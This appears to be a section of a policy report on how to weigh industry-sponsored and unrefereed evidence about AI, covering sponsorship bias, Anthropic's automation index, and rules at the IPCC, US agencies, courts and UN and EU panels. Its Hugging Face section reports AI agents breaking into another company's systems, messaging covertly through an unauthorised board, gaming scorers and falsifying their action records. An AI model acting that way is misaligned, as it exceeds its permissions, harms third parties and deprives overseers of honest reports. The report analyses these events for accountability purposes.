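The best measurements of sponsorship come from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. A risk ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in the sponsored studies:

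| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | Not given |

If 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. The data on harms are too limited to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

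Careless methods don't explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients or following them up, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues infer a bias that the standard checklists do not capture. A sponsor might, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative but run the trial itself flawlessly. Referees who check only whether the researchers ran the trial properly would miss this.

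To illustrate an effect of this size, suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials give favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of all results would then be favourable. If sponsors turned 27% of the unfavourable results into favourable ones, the favourable share would rise to 63.5%, which matches the risk ratio of 1.27.

| | Independent trial | Sponsored trial |
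|---|---|---|
| Favourable result if the drug works | 80% | 85% |
| Favourable result if it doesn't | 20% | 42% |
| Chance that the drug works after a favourable result | 80% | 67% |
| Chance that it works after an unfavourable result | 20% | 20% |

The likelihood ratio of a favourable result falls from 4 to about 2, so the sponsored trial is still worth reading. An unfavourable result is as strong evidence as before, because the sponsor in this example never turns a success into a failure.

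Combining many studies may not remove the problem. In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, 40% of the industry-supported analyses recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, although the researchers had found a significant one in an earlier comparison matched by drug and disease.

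These figures do not transfer directly to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can measure sponsorship effects in medicine because most trials declare their funding and trials within an area are often similar. AI evaluations are much less uniform. Even within biomedicine, less is known about how funding affects basic research than about how it affects clinical trials, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

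Which result an AI developer wants is also harder to tell than it is for a drug company. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI company may want its model to look safe to regulators and powerful to investors, and reporting a dangerous ability can also advertise the model. A reader who suspects bias in an AI report may therefore not know whether to adjust its estimate up or down.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

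Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, has this ambiguity. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as the level where AI "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

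Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of a task Claude had done. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes some evidence of that risk. In a study of more than 130 models, those acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for actual performance. But those judges were marking the quality of answers, so the bias in Anthropic's ratings could be smaller or go the other way.

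The 26% also depends on where the rater draws the line between close direction and supervision. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, so rating a tenth of that one level higher would raise Claude's share to about 32%. If Anthropic used the same model and instructions each time, the increase since February is better supported than the August figure, because a constant bias would affect both months.

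The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people have to check what Claude does.

Earlier claims about Claude's work justify some caution. In 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, then added that this was true of many teams but not all. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside attempt to check the claim, estimated a company-wide share nearer 50%. But Anthropic has also volunteered limits to its figures. According to The Decoder, it conceded in 2026 that an eightfold figure for code almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain.

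### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports appeared about six weeks later, on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model operating with reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

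*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covered what OpenAI had still not disclosed. METR and Redwood produced one joint report, though the headline might suggest they reported separately, and METR's copy describes Greenblatt as contracting with METR for the work. OpenAI's account drew partly on METR and Redwood's investigation, so where the two reports agree, they don't fully corroborate each other. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

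They did obtain unusually direct evidence. Over six days at OpenAI, they analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions.

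OpenAI planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of them duplicates. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Each return visit led them to revise the report substantially, so a version based on the first two days would have been much less reliable.

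OpenAI also helped choose the questions. It set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, their instructions and reasoning, and what they did. OpenAI suggested the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, which was reasonable because an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by the intended route. But the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. After the two sides had settled the scope, OpenAI disclosed in a conference talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. The report is therefore much better evidence about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI had been careless.

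As with Anthropic's index, the company's own model did much of the analysis. The investigators did not have time to read so many long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had lied. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

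### Institutes, campaigners and their funders

Non-profits also have a stake in their results, since a campaign group would struggle to justify its work to donors if its research showed that its main fear was groundless. A paper from MIRI that finds the race to superhuman AI dangerous should be treated with the same scepticism as a developer's paper that finds its model safe. Organisations of every kind also tend to cite their own work, as the count of public comments showed. Unlike developers, however, campaigners mostly rely on public evidence. The blogger who challenged GovAI's claims about bioweapons did so just by looking up its citations, but there are no public records for checking Anthropic's 26%.

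Another criticism concerns the AI safety field as a whole. In the refereed article *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe overlapping groups linked by concern about human extinction and by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. They argue that web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions both recruit people and produce the field's knowledge, so that shared moral convictions and factual claims reinforce one another. If so, ten reports from the field may contain far fewer than ten independent judgements.

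Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related complaint about research on existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021), an unrefereed paper. When they released it, Cremer said that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising the movement's leading figures could cost them funding, and that some people had tried to stop publication. She said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. This is Cremer's side of a dispute, but a researcher who expects to lose a grant may stay silent even if the funder would have welcomed the criticism.

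Some defenders told Cremer and Kemp that the community was already diverse and open to criticism. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, publicly offered to fund in-depth critical work. Funding may also be concentrated because no one else has been interested. These replies address motive and openness more than independence, because a critic paid by the same donor still depends on that donor. But nobody seems to have compared the field's results by funder, as Lundh and colleagues did for drug studies, so the size of any bias is unknown.

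Other critics think industry money makes researchers too relaxed about risk. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and argue that such funding can influence which questions academics ask. The counts by Strauss and colleagues offer only slight support, since university papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues almost as rarely as company papers did. Companies can also point to damaging results they have published, including OpenAI's account of the July attack. That is a fair reply about published results, but it doesn't show what the companies chose not to study or publish.

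### What disclosure, access, replication and audit can repair

When a report discloses its funding and methods, readers know where to be suspicious, but they may still be unable to check its findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. The full protocol was available for 359 of them, but only five made their data available to others. Among trials funded exclusively by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

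Outside access lets somebody other than the company examine the data. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no editorial control but could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how fast Anthropic was progressing. The terms and results of this assessment differ from those of the Hugging Face investigation:

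| | Hugging Face investigation | Assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Transcripts, messages and talks with staff | Training data and metrics, scores for unreleased models, interviews |
| Company's power over the text | Could remove non-public information | Could remove non-public information |
| What it removed | Little of importance, apart from some context about the main model | Much of the evidence METR found most informative |
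| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's model | No fee; METR has received free access and model use from companies it works with |

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the report. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed much of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI but was very uncertain about this. According to AP, it warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work that is hard to grade.

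The result gives no sign that Anthropic had been exaggerating. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic's compares research with and without AI, while METR's main figure compares recent progress with earlier progress.

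Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. METR said the redactions forced the public to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot". He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it doesn't make the report easier to verify. METR relies on donations and takes no fees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it still needs companies to keep inviting it in.

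Replication guards against honest mistakes, lucky results and deliberate distortion because a second team repeats the work. To replicate the automation index, people or another company's model would rate a sample of the same tasks. Other developers could also publish their own figures, as Anthropic suggests, but similar figures would not show that Anthropic had rated its tasks correctly. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the Hugging Face attack without the model that led it.

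An independent audit goes further than access by invitation, because the auditor decides what to examine and the company cannot veto the findings. It is the only one of these remedies that covers questions a company would rather leave out. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, a thorough investigation of an AI incident would require, among other things, that investigators be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could not run the main model, and the training was out of scope.

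In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators permanently in the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's evaluators would come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of employees. Their tasks would include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key measurements. McCandlish said in November that METR's assessment had begun well before this promise and was separate from it. Neither company appears to have published anything by an embedded evaluator. Whether the scheme amounts to an audit will depend on who appoints and pays the evaluators and whether they can publish a finding that the company wants to remove.

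## What rules do official bodies apply to unrefereed sources?

Official bodies that assess evidence about AI generally accept unrefereed sources, as do the older institutions they take as models. They differ in who checks a source and in what happens when somebody finds a mistake. The International AI Safety Report leaves the choice of sources to its expert writers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) prefers refereed work but accepts other reports. American agencies may have to commission their own review, and American judges treat peer review as one consideration among several. A sensible rule is not enough by itself, since the IPCC published its most embarrassing error even though its procedures already told authors to check the source.

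### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project. For the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 96 experts considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. They acknowledge that some of their sources are not peer-reviewed, because the field is developing so quickly, but promise to cite only high-quality ones. They list six indicators of quality. A good source:

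- makes an original contribution that advances the field;
- deals thoroughly and accurately with earlier research;
- discusses possible objections in good faith;
- describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically;
- makes the limitations of those methods clear;
- has been influential among scientists.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) called the same six points "criteria". "Indicators" is the better word, because a paper published last month may be excellent but can't yet have been influential.

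A reader can judge most of these indicators from the text, without examining the data or running the code, so they help writers exclude careless work but offer little protection against false data. The disavowed MIT paper on scientific discovery would have scored well, because it made an original claim, described its method in detail and attracted immediate attention. The laboratory trial of novices would also have scored well, and more deservedly. Influence is the weakest of the six indicators, since people may cite a paper because it is surprising or alarming.

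Limiting the report to refereed work would have excluded important evidence. Companies hold much of the evidence, and the 2025 edition notes that much of the research relevant to biological and chemical risk is classified. One of the more important facts it reported was that a leading developer had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". No journal had reviewed this company's judgement of its own product, but a policymaker would have wanted to know about it.

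Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of review for the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. About 30 civil society organisations commented, as did 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

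Few journal articles get so many reviewers, but the writers have the final say and adopt comments "where appropriate" after considering them. No outsider can delay publication as a journal editor could. This stops governments and companies from softening findings they dislike, but it also makes the report's quality depend heavily on the writers' judgement. Some reviewers also have ties to the writers. SaferAI, a civil society organisation that commented, employs one of the chapter leads, and GovAI employs another member of the writing group.

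Even an annual report can be out of date when it appears. The 2025 edition refers readers to Bengio's update on advances made after the experts had finished writing. The project later added shorter Key Updates, the first two in October and November 2025, because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The November update acknowledges three people by name for comments, while the 2026 edition acknowledges dozens of individuals and organisations. If that reflects the amount of outside review, the project gained speed partly by having fewer people check the text.

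### Asterisks and references

An asterisk in the 2026 reference list marks a work published by a for-profit AI company, or one with more than half its authors from such a company. The Key Updates use asterisks too. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers can get past a model's safeguards about half the time, given ten attempts. The figure comes from results that AI developers reported, and both sources cited for the chart have asterisks. The summary of highlights at the front gives the finding without asterisks, so an official who read only the summary would not learn that the evidence came from industry.

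The reference list also gives an idea of how much unrefereed work the 2026 edition uses. The table classifies 251 of the list's 1,451 references by how the list cites them. The first group mostly concerns how AI systems work and what they can do, and the second mostly concerns society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

| Type of source | References 1–154 | References 1355–1451 |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 81 (53%) | 10 (10%) |
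| Journal articles | 22 (14%) | 38 (39%) |
| Conference proceedings, books and chapters | 18 (12%) | 14 (14%) |
| Other, including system cards, institute reports, web pages, laws, news and workshop papers | 33 (21%) | 35 (36%) |
| *Marked with an asterisk* | *58 (38%)* | *8 (8%)* |

Journals, proceedings and books account for 26% of the first group and 54% of the second. The groups come from the two ends of the list, so they can't represent the whole list, but they show how much the share varies by subject. The 26% also somewhat understates the share of refereed work, because the list sometimes cites the preprint of a paper that a conference later accepted. For example, it cites the 2020 preprint that introduced the vision transformer, an influential image-recognition method, though the paper appeared at ICLR in 2021.

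None of the 92 journal articles, conference papers and books in the two groups has an asterisk. They include a 2022 paper by OpenAI researchers on training models to follow instructions, and "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper, written mostly by Google employees, that introduced the design behind today's language models. Both should have an asterisk by the report's definition. In these groups, at least, the asterisk seems to disappear once a journal or conference has published the work, so a missing asterisk doesn't show that the authors were independent of industry. The asterisk also covers only one kind of stake. A safety ranking of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has none because the institute is a non-profit.

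### The climate panel and the Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC, founded in 1988 to assess climate research for governments, is the usual model for bodies of this kind. Bommasani (2025) describes its process in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors based on expertise, geography, gender and discipline. The authors work in three groups, on physical science, impacts and ways of limiting climate change, and their drafts go through several rounds of outside review. They aim for reasoned agreement rather than voting.

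The IPCC also uses fixed terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. The International AI Safety Report mostly describes agreement and disagreement in ordinary prose, although the 2026 edition added scenarios and forecasts based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

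The IPCC's current procedures give priority to refereed literature but accept reports from governments, companies, research institutes and other organisations. Authors must assess the quality and validity of every source before they use it. If a source is not publicly available, they must send a copy to the staff who support their working group, so that reviewers can ask to see it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information under the rules, which also exclude blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications. The IPCC also sets a date by which a journal must have accepted a scientific paper, which was 31 January 2021 for the physical-science volume of its sixth assessment. Many of the 81 preprints in the first group of AI references would have missed a similar deadline.

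IPCC reports have relied on grey literature much more for some subjects than for others. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, cited an analysis of about 14,000 references in the panel's 2001 assessment. Refereed journal articles made up 84% of references on physical science, 59% on impacts and 36% on limiting climate change. The AI references show the opposite pattern, with the technical material relying least on journals. Climate physicists normally publish in journals, while AI engineers post preprints and companies issue system cards, so a rule that works for climate physics could exclude most of the technical evidence on AI.

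The IPCC's best-known failure came from grey literature. In its 2007 volume on impacts, a chapter on Asia stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", was very high. The source was a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an Indian glaciologist's remarks. No refereed study supported the claim. A similar passage in a 1996 report had projected heavy losses of ice outside the polar regions by 2350, and glaciologists who later traced the claim in a letter to *Science* suggested that somebody had confused the two dates.

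A careful reader could have spotted the problem without knowing any glaciology, because the next sentence in the chapter contradicted the claim that the glaciers would vanish by 2035. It projected that they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by that year. The 500,000 figure was also many times the area of ice in the Himalayas.

The passage had gone through the IPCC's full review. One expert reviewer pointed the authors to published research on growing glaciers in the neighbouring Karakoram range, and the Japanese government questioned the statement. The authors kept the date. The review failed because reviewers could only advise, and nobody made the authors resolve the objections. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated and the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The physical-science volume, written by a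 group that included glacier specialists, did not contain the claim.

Refereed sources would have prevented this error. Excluding campaign groups would still have left similar errors, such as the same volume's overstatement of how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, which relied on information from a Dutch government agency.

The UN Secretary-General and the chair of the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the process had worked well overall, but it recommended that review editors, who oversee the handling of comments, identify the most important objections and that authors answer those in detail. It also said the panel should state more clearly which kinds of grey literature were unacceptable and should flag unrefereed sources in its reports. The earlier rules had already called for flagging, but the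 council found few flagged sources in the 2007 assessment. It also criticised authors writing about impacts for expressing high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them.

The IPCC adopted much of this in 2010 and 2011. It tightened its guidance on sources and uncertainty, introduced a conflict-of-interest policy and set up a procedure for handling alleged errors, but it did not keep the flag on unrefereed sources. The International AI Safety Report therefore marks industry sources more visibly than the IPCC marks unrefereed ones, though readers of either have to check the reference list to work out what has been refereed.

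### American agencies

An American agency may consider a comment that cites a preprint. When it makes a rule, it must consider the significant points that commenters raise, whatever sources they use. Stricter requirements apply to scientific information that the agency itself publishes or endorses.

The main rule is a bulletin on peer review that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, issued in December 2004. It requires federal agencies to arrange peer review before they publish "influential scientific information", which means information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The agency can usually decide how formal the review is. Tougher rules apply to scientific assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that are novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent.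 For these assessments, the reviewers must normally come from outside the agency, and the agency must publish their report and respond to it in writing.

Suppose the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote an assessment of how much AI models help people make biological weapons, and regulators planned to base costly safety requirements on it. The institute would probably have to commission an outside review even if every study it cited had appeared in a journal. This makes sense, since regulators need to know whether the whole assessment is sound. If the studies were all preprints, the bulletin would not forbid using them, but the reviewers could question whether they supported the conclusions.

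The bulletin does not treat journal publication as conclusive either. OMB pointed out that the intensity of review varies widely between journals and that an agency may need more rigorous review. Under OMB's broader 2002 guidelines on information quality, independently peer-reviewed information can be presumed objective, but a critic can rebut the presumption. Anyone affected by information that an agency has published can ask the agency to correct it.

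When OMB proposed the requirements, critics feared that extra reviews would give opponents of regulation another way to delay it. The bulletin exempts some material, including certain national security information and urgent health and safety warnings. The national security exemption could matter a good deal for AI, because governments are least willing to publish the most sensitive tests of cyber and biological capabilities.

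In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which sets nine standards for science that agencies conduct or use. The science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, structured so that its hypotheses can be proved false, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must generally publish the data, analyses and models behind influential scientific information, within legal limits such as privacy law.

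Few scientists would object to the list, which resembles what supporters of open science have sought for years. Critics object mainly to enforcement. The order has each agency's head assign a senior appointee to oversee alleged violations and correct scientific information. In an open letter organised by the campaign group Stand Up for Science, thousands of signatories argued that this would let political officials reject findings they disliked while claiming to defend rigour. The administration argues that public trust has fallen and many published findings can't be reproduced, so agencies should show their evidence.

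Both arguments apply to AI. If officials applied the standards strictly, they would count against both Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of its research and METR's redacted assessment of the company, because outsiders can't see the underlying data. If officials applied them selectively, an appointee could accept one company's secret figures and reject another's. Peer review is only one of the nine standards, so the outcome would depend a lot on who weighed it against the other eight.

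### Expert evidence in court

American judges have to decide whether a jury may hear an expert whose research has not been peer reviewed. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1993. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their sons' birth defects. Published human studies of the drug had not found this effect. The families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of the published human data. The lower courts excluded their testimony, partly because the reanalysis had not been published or peer reviewed.

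The Supreme Court rejected a rigid test and told trial judges to assess whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid. They could ask:

- whether somebody can test the theory, and has done so;
- whether it has undergone peer review and publication;
- how often the technique produces errors;
- whether standards control its use;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

Justice Harry Blackmun explained that review by other scientists makes it more likely that someone will spot a method's flaws. But he noted that publication "does not necessarily correlate with reliability", and that some good ideas are too new or too specialised to have been published. Peer review is therefore relevant but not decisive. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to technical and other experts, which would include a software engineer testifying about an AI system.

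The families still lost when the case returned to the court of appeals. The judges asked whether the experts had done their research independently or for the lawsuit, and they considered research that scientists had begun for other reasons more credible. Peer review could give research done only for the lawsuit some of that credibility, but these experts had not published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal. Under this approach, review matters most when the author has a stake in the result. It would be reasonable to treat a company's report on its own model the same way.

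*Daubert* governs federal trials, and some state courts use other tests. It decides only whether a jury may hear the expert's evidence. The other side can still cross-examine the expert and call its own, but when a legislator's adviser reads a white paper, there may be nobody present to challenge it.

### The UN and EU panels

The UN General Assembly resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 has no rules on which sources the panel may use, including whether they must be refereed. It calls for an annual report that brings together existing research and is relevant to policy without recommending specific policies. The panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, were to present the report at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution does have rules on conflicts of interest,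 and it limits how many members may share a nationality or employer.

That gap matters more now that Bengio and his colleagues have narrowed their work. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as more extreme dangers, but for 2026 they concentrated on risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN panel. Bommasani, writing before the panel took shape, thought its function was unclear. He also feared that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 had jeopardized its role.

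Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models. A regulation of March 2025 allows the panel up to 60 members. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. An alert must describe the relevant facts and give reasons, and it may include information the experts have gathered themselves. The Act does not require any of the information in an alert to be refereed.

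A low threshold is reasonable for an alert, which does not itself penalise anyone but may lead the Commission to demand documents from the company or evaluate the model. A mistaken alert wastes time and may damage a company's reputation, but waiting for a journal to approve a paper could take most of a year, while people are already using the model. The Commission would need stronger evidence to fine a company or restrict a model.

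### Should NeurIPS lead?

Bommasani distinguishes three tasks: producing evidence, bringing it together and establishing what scientists agree on. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best available attempt at the second, but he argues that nobody is doing the third for AI policy and that NeurIPS should. The conference attracted more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, and policymakers know its name. International summits are too political for the job, in his view, and other conferences are narrower or less prestigious. (Bommasani has a close view of the existing system, since he belonged to the report's writing group in 2024 and 2026.)

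He proposes three cheap trials. A permanent working group would work toward agreement throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. For one year, a special track would invite papers that survey scientists' views or analyse conflicting evidence. At the conference, researchers would debate a disputed question, with surveys before and after to measure how far they agreed.

His two sample topics are fairly technical. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to use "state of the art" evaluations, but scientists have not agreed which evaluations qualify. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model should determine whether the law covers it. Some favour this test, others think it measures risk poorly, and others would combine it with other measures. Agreement on either question would help regulators even if scientists remained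 divided about the probability of a catastrophe.

Some people object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already invites papers on regulation and has often widened its scope. Others say that AI researchers disagree too much, but he points out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly and argues that people can agree on how to resolve an uncertainty. For example, according to the 2025 safety report, there is now broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openly released models by how much they add to existing dangers.

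Industry influence is a harder problem. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies and that industry is well represented among its leaders and attendees. He thinks NeurIPS could manage this influence much as it manages referees' conflicts of interest. But a referee with a conflict can step aside from one paper, whereas a consensus on which models the law should cover would affect the employers of many participants. The membership is also weighted towards computer science, so its views on evaluations would carry more authority than its views on law.

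Consensus can distort the evidence. Bommasani cites critics of the IPCC who argue that seeking consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes and plays down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a statement limited to what they all accept could leave out the question that matters most to a government. The IPCC partly allows for this by describing alternative interpretations, and NeurIPS would need to publish the range of opinion along with any agreed text.

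### The rules compared

| Body | What it admits | Who checks it | How it marks uncertainty | How it corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Refereed and unrefereed work that its writers judge to be of high quality | The writers, with comments from specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society | Describes disagreement and gaps in prose; adds some forecasts | Can revise findings in later editions and Key Updates |
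| IPCC | Mainly refereed work; reports from governments, companies and other organisations; no blogs or social media | Authors, outside experts and governments, with review editors overseeing the replies | Fixed terms for probability and confidence | A formal procedure for alleged errors, adopted in 2011 |
| US federal agencies | Any source, but influential information that they publish needs peer review | Reviewers chosen by the agency, from outside it for the most important assessments | The 2025 order requires them to communicate error and uncertainty | Requests for correction; the 2025 order gives a senior appointee a role |
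| US federal courts | Expert testimony that the judge finds reliable, refereed or not | The judge, then the opposing side through cross-examination | The judge may consider the error rate; experts explain the rest | Opposing evidence and appeal |
| UN scientific panel | Existing research; the founding resolution sets no test for sources | The panel's 40 members | Not specified in the resolution | Not specified in the resolution |
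| EU scientific panel | Facts and reasons that support an alert, refereed or not | The panel's experts, then the Commission | Reasons given in the alert; no fixed scale in the AI Act | The Commission can investigate before acting |

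## Should lawmakers wait for peer-reviewed evidence?

Lawmakers should not require peer-reviewed evidence for every AI rule. How much evidence they need depends on how much the rule costs, how much harm it might prevent and how easily they could reverse a mistake. Weak evidence can justify an inexpensive requirement to report accidents, but a ban on releasing a model needs much stronger evidence. Researchers who argue about "evidence-based" AI policy disagree about this less than they seem to. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024, partly for lack of evidence, and a year later signed a law that requires companies to disclose more evidence.

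### The evidence dilemma

Governments can act early on thin evidence or wait while harm may occur, a choice the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". The 2025 edition warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and that delay might leave society unprepared or even make a risk impossible to mitigate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more weight to the damage a bad rule can do, warning that acting on limited evidence might lead to "ineffective or even harmful policies", while waiting could leave society vulnerable.

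The 2026 edition traces the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to companies knowing more about their systems than anyone else does. Waiting helps more with the scientific gaps. Researchers may well devise better tests in the next two years, but journals can't review a company's unpublished results unless the company decides to release them or a law requires disclosure.

### Three positions

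Rishi Bommasani and a group of mostly academic co-authors have argued that AI policy should rest on credible evidence and help to produce more of it. In 2024 they wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make major commitments. The argument for this standard is that regulators who act on speculation may burden a useful technology while missing the harms it already causes. Bommasani and his co-authors want researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine.

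The group does not treat peer review as the only way to decide whether evidence is credible. It notes that health policy relies on trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. In 2025 the group recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. It also favoured defences that would be useful even without AI, such as better cybersecurity.

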